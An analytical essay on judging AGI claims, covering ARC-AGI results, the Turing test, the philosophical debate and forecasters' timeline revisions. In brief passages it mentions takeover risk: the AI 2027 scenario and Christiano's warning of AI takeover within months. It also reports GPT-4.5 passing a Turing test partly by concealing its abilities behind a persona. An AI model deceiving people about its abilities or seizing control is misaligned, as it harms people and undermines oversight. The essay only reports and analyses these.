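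Transfer can fail even within one benchmark. Before launching its third test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

Low scores need interpreting too. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency in its scoring formula, so a player who needs twice as many moves as a human gets a quarter of the credit. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten. A model that finished every level in about 3.6 times the human number of moves would get the same score.

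Philosophers call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and this time Newton's theory was at fault.

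Someone who believes that language models can't handle new problems may see one get a surprisingly high score on a test. They can give up the belief, or they can keep it and suppose that the questions leaked, that the developers tuned the model for the test, or that the test measures something else. All of these responses are logically consistent with the score, and people tend to give up whatever they trusted least beforehand. But if they blame a leak, others can check whether there was one.

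### Whether behaviour is enough

Some critics would reject the inference even from a faultless test, because they think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. The issue came to a head in *Nature* in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published an essay titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" Their argument, which Johnson summarises for the University of California, goes roughly like this:

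1. General intelligence is competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. Individual humans have it.
2. It therefore can't require anything that individual humans lack, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every subject. It needn't work as a human brain does either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and should judge machines in the same way.
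4. Current models converse adequately, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. We credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
5. So current models have general intelligence.

The essay sorts the evidence into three tiers: conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, expert performance, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. It claims only the first two for the models of early 2026, and does not require the third because so few people reach it. It answers many objections by comparing models with people. For example, it responds to the objection that models hallucinate by saying that people have false memories, and to the objection that models have no bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

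Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* and at greater length on Marcus's site. Their argument also has five steps:

1. AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations.
2. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train for them, so a high score is weak evidence of that competence.
3. Different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, without being able to reason flexibly about anything else.
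4. Outside tests, models depend on people to set and correct their tasks, become unstable when medical questions change slightly, and have had only modest economic effects.
5. So AGI has not arrived, and the claim that it has depends on redefining it.

They disagree partly about how well models cope with unfamiliar work, which more observation could settle. Some of the reply's evidence is already out of date. It dismissed AI proofs of isolated Erdős problems as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, but ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath seven months later. Nobody could now make the argument about mathematics in the same form.

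The other disagreement is about whether anything besides behaviour matters. The reply's best evidence that it does is itself behavioural. When models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often gave the same ratings, but people became less confident or withheld judgment when there was little evidence, while the models stayed confident. A test that scored confidence as well as answers would have shown this difference. The finding therefore supports observing more kinds of behaviour much more strongly than it supports the claim that behavioural evidence is insufficient.

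In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. This proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But a table with an entry for every 30-word message in a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. A model that copes with messages nobody has sent before must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. His argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

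His argument about evidence is more persuasive. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if she knew that people had spent years making realistic fakes, she would be right to look more closely. Likewise, developers built language models to produce humanlike text, so an exam result is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person, even though Chen and his co-authors are right that fairness requires one definition of intelligence for both.

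In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want cognitive behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. By that standard, no machine could qualify once people understood it, and neither could humans if neuroscience fully explained them. Leon Bergen also disputes how much anyone knows, telling Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

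Both sides also have trouble with the term "general intelligence". The essay begins with a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It later calls the demand for a body anthropocentric, but Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects that the definition was already anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the essay for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and a reader could accept that current models have general intelligence but deny that they are AGI.

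The reply is historically doubtful because it describes economic definitions of AGI as a later dilution, when Mark Gubrud's original 1997 definition was already about replacing human minds at work. In April 2026, Semafor reported that Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term, had said AGI was already here. His opinion doesn't settle what the term means, but it makes it hard to insist that current models plainly fail to meet the original definition.

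Critics say that models need far more data than children to learn anything. The essay answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. But under François Chollet's definition of intelligence, on which the ARC tests are based, the faster learner is more intelligent. Two people could agree on everything a model can do and how it learned to do it, and still disagree about whether its speed of learning matters to its intelligence.

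### When it is fair to change the standard

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accuse others of weakening the standard for AGI. The more familiar charge is that sceptics raise it each time a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes a friend of the writer who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, but it cites no survey on this. It also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

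Changing a standard can be justified. A school that finds pupils can pass its reading test by guessing should replace the test. A revision is fair if people had said beforehand that the test was an imperfect proxy for what they cared about, and if someone can show its flaw without citing the pass as evidence. The reading test would be flawed even if every pupil had failed it. A revision is evasive if it comes only after a pass and the critic's sole complaint about the old standard is that a machine has met it. The new standard should also be definite enough for a system to meet, because otherwise the critic has withdrawn the test without replacing it.

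In 1973, the AI pioneer Allen Newell hoped that progress in chess would bring progress across a range of mental abilities, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which Chollet introduced the first ARC test. That didn't happen. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess, like every weaker chess program. People who then stopped treating chess as a measure of general intelligence had a sound reason, which would have held even if Deep Blue had lost.

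### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Philosophers and scientists argued about what a pass would show long before any machine managed one. Some thought the test was too easy because people are fallible judges, an objection that dates from at least 1964. Others thought it was too hard because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

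Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled version of the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* essay.) They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then decided which was human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the AI system 50% of the time.

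| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without one | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old, interrogators in both groups of participants picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The persona rarely typed more than five words, left off full stops and didn't pretend to know much about the world. This suited the interrogators, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. GPT-4.5 therefore passed partly by concealing what it could do. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure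 of humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part.

ELIZA's score is probably the most useful result for judging whether sceptics unfairly changed their criteria after GPT-4.5 passed. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, in part because some interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. The test therefore doesn't rank systems by intelligence, and that would be just as true if GPT-4.5 had failed. A philosopher who had rejected the test decades earlier can consistently dismiss the result. Someone who endorsed it until 2025 has more to explain, but can fairly cite ELIZA's score as a reason to change their view.

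Sceptics still have to admit that ordinary people could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person in a short chat, and many would once have said that no machine could do this without thinking. Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions of the test, with longer conversations, expert interrogators or payment for correct answers. A sceptic who switches to one of these ought to say what a pass would prove before anyone runs it.

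### Three ARC tests

ARC's makers made unusually detailed statements about what their tests would show, so it is possible to check whether they changed their minds.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet hypothesized that a system with human-level skill at the puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this idea "highly speculative" and possibly quite wrong. He acknowledged that nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, that unintelligent shortcuts might exist, and that an interactive format could be better.

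ARC Prize (2024) made bolder claims when it announced its million-dollar competition in June 2024. It called ARC-AGI the only evaluation that measures general intelligence, said that a solution was "on the critical path towards AGI", and said that more scale would not enable language models to learn new skills. The best score on ARC-AGI at the time was 34%.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating, which later led some forecasters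 to revisit their timelines. It also wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 wasn't AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

Most of this was fair. Chollet had described the test's limits five years earlier, and ARC Prize had been working on a successor since 2022. The flaw was also visible without o3, because a large combination of low-compute competition entries could by then solve 81% of the private puzzles, and nobody thought they were close to AGI. The June announcement is the weak point. "On the critical path" means a step towards AGI, not its arrival, but a reader told that this was the only measure of general intelligence could reasonably feel by December that the standard had changed. The prediction about scale was also hard to disprove. After o3 succeeded, ARC Prize credited a new architecture while admitting that it could only speculate about how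 o3 worked.

The second test, released in March 2025, used the same format with harder puzzles. ARC Prize had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on it, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. GPT-5, a later model, scored between 10% and 18%, so the gap was real. It closed quickly, and Alberto notes that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the first two tests.

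*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI tests, describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. The test makers were less reactive than this suggests. Chollet included an interactive test in his list of improvements in 2019, and ARC Prize had begun work on one by December 2024, before the second test was released.

| Test | What its makers said beforehand | What happened |
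|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2019: a useful but unvalidated proxy. June 2024: a solution is on the critical path to AGI | o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | It would be hard for o3 and easy for people | GPT-5.6 was above 90% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | To beat it, an AI must match human efficiency on unseen games. Rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI | Astra saturated it in September 2026 with OpenAI's adapter |

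*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the third test, calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will need new tests as AI improves. Publicity was again less precise than the technical writing. Semafor reported that the test would warn when true AGI arrived, but it attributes to Chollet only the claim that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress. When Astra produced such a rise, ARC Prize called it progress and declined to call it AGI, as it had said it would.

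Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is his answer to critics who might complain that question writers can keep finding ones that AI fails. The standard is fair in that he published it early and anyone can contribute a task. But although one good counterexample refutes a claim of AGI, failing to find one doesn't quite confirm it, because the designers may only have run out of ideas for now. A system that does nearly all human work could also miss the label because it fails one odd kind of puzzle, and Chen and his co-authors would object that people have blind spots too.

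### Lowering the bar

Evaluators can also relax their standards in a model's favor. *ARC-AGI-3* said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". ARC Prize's leaderboard now lists the score Astra got with OpenAI's adapter. This change has a justification that doesn't depend on Astra's success, although its timing is suspicious because it appeared along with the model that benefited from it. The original objection was to harnesses full of strategies that people had devised for these games, whereas the adapter lets the model keep its own reasoning, as human players do.

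Anyone who treated Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI is harder to defend. ARC Prize had said in advance that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and nobody has since produced independent evidence that it does. OpenAI's charter instead requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% but reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. Greg Brockman gave no criterion when he called Astra AGI, so he may not have relied on the ARC score. But an OpenAI supporter who cites that score has replaced a standard about work with one about games after the model did well at games, which is as evasive as a sceptic suddenly losing interest in a test.

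One proposal for keeping the standard for AGI from shifting in either direction is to ask what people would have called AGI before the current models existed. The LessWrong post *AGI is Here*, written about two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 in February 2026, uses the standard its author would "probably" have set in 2018: a system that could think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most human tasks in a meaningful way. The author considers the first three criteria met and the last debatable, since the models can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this to their harnesses. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI".

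A standard written down in 2018 couldn't have been designed to favor or exclude a 2026 model, but the author reconstructed this one from memory after weeks of being impressed by the new models. The memory may have shifted toward what those models can do. The standard also requires a model only to "meaningfully attempt" the tasks, which is a lower bar than doing them well. The author acknowledges that people who talk about AGI often mean more, including continual learning, full perception and control of robots. The post states its criteria openly, so readers can dispute them. One commenter replied that the models' competence drops sharply outside coding, and another that they still couldn't replace a junior remote worker.

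The proposal works better with documents than with memories. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "most economically valuable work," a far more demanding standard than the four criteria in the post. Gubrud's older definition is also about replacing human workers, while the standard in Chollet's 2019 paper is efficient learning. Because these standards differ, going back to 2018 doesn't produce a single verdict on today's models, but it does prevent people from attributing an uncheckable definition to their younger selves.

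## How forecasters revised their dates after capability jumps

When someone who used to say AGI hadn't arrived calls a new model AGI, they may have changed either their estimate of AI's capabilities or their definition of AGI. A forecast that gives a date for a specific milestone is less ambiguous, and several prominent forecasters have published enough of these to show how they reacted to each unexpected jump in capability. Judging those reactions requires a standard that doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive.

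### How much a rational forecaster should move

A rational forecaster's probability should, on average, stay the same. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this rule into a test of how much people change their minds. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

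The proof is short. If a probability moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

Because q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft gives the example of someone estimating the probability of two heads while watching two coin tosses. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is also 3/16.

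Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some date goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.4, then to 0.7. The changes are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, so the movement, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. Her uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the start and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the end, so she is no more certain after three revisions than she was before them.

That doesn't prove she updated irrationally, because the two quantities have to match only on average. In the coin example they don't match on any single path. A single path can show that a forecaster updated irrationally only if the movement is very large. For someone who starts at 50%, it would have to exceed about 2 before Augenblick and Rabin could reject rational updating with 95% confidence. One path can never show that a forecaster moved too little.

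The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Excess movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget their starting point, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. However, the test misses some predictable revisions. At p = 0.5, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever q is, so someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass.

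### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people became more worried about catastrophe from misaligned AI each time a better model came out. If they could have predicted that models would improve, he argued, they should have been that worried already. He caught himself making a similar mistake. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt intuitively more inclined to think that he might be in a simulation himself, even though the paper showed only what he already expected.

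The same reasoning limits how far forecasters can expect their probabilities to move. No forecaster should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a forecaster who gave a claim a 10% probability thought there was a 60% chance of raising it to 20%, their expected future probability would be at least 12%, so their current probability should already be at least that high.

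Some predictable changes are reasonable. Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance should usually expect to lower that estimate, since the claim is probably false and evidence tends to point towards the truth. A small chance of a large rise balances the likely small falls. Carlsmith adds that a person can expect to become more worried for a while. Suppose they think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving and would then carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 8%. Their estimate of the overall risk will probably rise to 10% when AGI arrives, before anyone learns whether the catastrophe will happen.

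A forecaster can reason correctly and still predict that her median date for AGI will probably move later. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a 30% chance in 2028 to 2030 and a 50% chance later, so that her median is the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, which she thinks is 80% likely, her probability for AGI by the end of 2030 should fall to 30/80, or 37.5%, and her median will move past 2030. Her expected probability for AGI by the end of 2030 is still 50%, so a sceptic who sees the median move later each year has not shown that she made an error. The movement test doesn't work on a series of median dates either, because a change of ten years may reflect a large change in probability or a tiny one.

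### The records of Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland have two of the longest public records of AGI forecasts. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

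| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
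| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced that April. Some of the early rows are much less certain than they look. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised this to 40%. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses at what those answers implied, so a change of ten percentage points appears in the table as a twenty-year shift. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI.

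The 2018 answer came from Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts questions with fixed resolution criteria. The question was about parity between human and machine intelligence, which AI might reach before it meets the definition used in the table. In 2020, Lifland answered a different Metaculus question, giving a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI", and he thinks he would have given a later date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts on such sites are about narrower tests, and this applies even within one person's record.

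Newspapers have made the changes in forecasts look larger by mixing up statistics. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. When Kokotajlo and Lifland published a new model in December 2025, several outlets, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old most likely year with a result from the new model that used Lifland's later assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

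Lifland's record is some evidence that he revised his forecasts too slowly. From 2021 to April 2025 he revised his median date five times, always to an earlier one. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be one in 16. He had started with a late date partly because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines. By July 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

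His probabilities also suggest that his 2021 estimate was too low for what was knowable then. That year he gave slightly over 10% to transformative AI by 2036. By January 2026 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies a probability of over 50% by 2036. By Carlsmith's rule, someone at 10% should see at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. A rational person's estimate can still rise that much, and transformative AI and AGI are not identical milestones.

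### o3 and Cowen's "AGI day"

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, four months after the model's first ARC results made headlines. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, something he knew when he saw it. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He didn't expect the markets to react, since investors already knew that AI was progressing rapidly, and he thought people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

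New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes Cowen's follow-up, in which he no longer minded if others refused to call o3 AGI and accepted that quite simple questions could trick it, but still maintained that it beat people on a vast array of topics. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, wrote that Cowen had "jumped the shark". Ethan Mollick, a management professor whom Willison (2025) quotes, took a middle position. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough to need human experts.

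Cowen's post doesn't give a probability or the date he previously expected, so nobody can tell how much o3 changed his view. His question to readers also depends on them accurately remembering what they used to expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had written down their expectations, barely changed them that month. Lifland brought his median forward by one year, mainly because of his own forecasting model, and Kokotajlo had pushed his back by a year in February.

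François Chollet drew a different lesson from the same period. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports his 2025 argument that making models bigger would not by itself produce flexible intelligence. GPT-4.5 was much larger than its predecessors but scored only about 10% on the first ARC test. Chollet credited recent progress, including o3's, to methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem. But o3 still scored no more than 2% on the second ARC test, and GPT-4.5 scored zero.

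Newer models soon beat those scores. Part of the argument still held, because Chollet had pointed to a kind of method that was already working. But within a year, anyone who had used the 2% as a reason to expect AGI late needed another reason.

### Two readings of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and some people took it as proof that progress had stalled. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Marcus argued in the New York Times that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. Others thought GPT-5 was about on trend. OpenAI had released several strong models since GPT-4, so users were judging the size of the jump against o3, which was only months old.

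A result exactly on trend should barely change the forecast of someone who expected the trend to continue, but it should change the forecast of someone who expected progress to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he revised his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development. The last two columns apply Augenblick and Rabin's measures to his figures.

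| Deadline | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Much of Greenblatt's reasoning relied on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days. In 2025 they were doubling about every 135 days, but Greenblatt had thought it plausible that they would grow much faster and reach eight hours by August. He therefore lengthened his timeline, even though progress was faster than the historical rate.

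He thought full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks AI can manage would have to double every 96 days to get there, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He estimated that automating research engineering would then probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research another three to 18 months. He also considered the argument that steady, fast progress made automation by 2033 more likely, but thought the disappointments outweighed it.

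When a reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model, he replied on Redwood Research's page that GPT-5 was mainly the occasion for writing and that most of his update came from the rest of the year. Krishnan treated one launch as decisive, so Greenblatt's revision is easier to defend, but it now seems to have gone in the wrong direction. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, and they soon grew faster than that. Kokotajlo pushed his median later, to the end of 2029, in the same month after talking with Greenblatt, so the two revisions are not independent evidence that longer timelines were right.

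### The coding agents of early 2026

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new tools to a powerful alien technology. Wiblin (2026) opens *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an account of how the mood changed, with this reversal. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was finishing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 persuaded tens of thousands of programmers that agents now worked.

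The underlying trend had changed much less than the mood. Wiblin's preferred measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 40 benchmarks. Since September 2024 it had been rising two to three times faster than before, including during the months when people thought progress had stalled. He knew of no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had emphasised, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. Instead, models had become reliable enough at each step to finish long tasks. People who had dismissed agents in October had arguably ignored the trend and reacted only when it made agents useful to them.

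By July 2026 Wiblin had shortened his own timeline by about a year, and he itemised the reasons. Five developments pointed to an earlier date:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone predicted.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly.
- Its Mythos model had put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule.
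- Letting models reason for longer had turned out to cost less than he thought.

The time horizons measured by METR were doubling every four months. One forecaster found this impressive, but he had expected it, so he didn't treat it as a reason to change his dates. Performance on messy work pointed to a later date. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm had hired staff and arranged the electricity, but it had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In January the forecaster would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he found that imaginable, and 2028 plausible.

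Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts by slightly more. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They mostly cited measurements, such as the time horizons of three new models and a shorter estimated doubling time for horizons.

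Kokotajlo based part of his revision on judgment. He had assumed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With time horizons doubling every four months, this change brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. He may have been right that three years was too demanding, but this part of the revision came from lowering the requirement rather than from faster progress.

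AI Futures Project's next update, originally planned for the second quarter, moved the dates only slightly earlier. The forecasters made separate estimates of when AI would reach the automated-coder milestone, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made the forecasters more confident, though they admitted that they might have chosen the inputs with their existing views in mind. From then on, their forecasts would also assume that development went as fast as was technically feasible, without government intervention. That assumption can only bring dates forward, so the later forecasts aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

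A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make it more certain. The group answered that uncertainty should fall on average, or the forecasters are doing something wrong, but that it could easily rise in any given year. This agrees with Augenblick and Rabin.

### Astra, mathematics and the METR report

After GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, people argued mostly about whether to call the model AGI. Forecasters made their largest changes to published dates two months later, after a series of results in mathematics and a report on how fast AI research was accelerating.

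Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, using an average of about three hours of computing per question on a high-end setting. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

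In July, Wiblin wrote that the renaissance in AI mathematics he once expected had not happened yet, but it happened within three months. He had also said that he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and would watch its performance on messy work instead. He had therefore already allowed for the new proofs, so they should change his forecast only a little, however spectacular they are.

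The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind much more. In June 2025, Patel (2025) put even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on it learning any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and found that models didn't improve with feedback the way his human editors did. He thought teaching a model through written instructions was like replacing a saxophone student after every mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

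In a video essay on 13 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That milestone is broader and probably harder than learning a white-collar job, but he now gives it an earlier date than he previously gave for the white-collar milestone. He cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

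The argument for Patel's new position was not new, however. In a reply posted under the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo had said that he and Patel disagreed seriously only about learning on the job. Kokotajlo expected AI to have this ability by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research and an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive years early. Patel had considered a similar possibility but put little weight on it in the short run. By November 2026 he had evidence that the acceleration had begun. On 5 November METR had published an assessment of Anthropic, based on internal data, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

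The same report prompted other revisions. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline forecast became an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, during 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked on AI governance for the US government, spoke of a material risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. Christiano had already revised his view in March, when he wrote that progress was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. A forecaster should expect a result that surprising about one time in ten, so it isn't by itself evidence that his 2021 forecast was careless.

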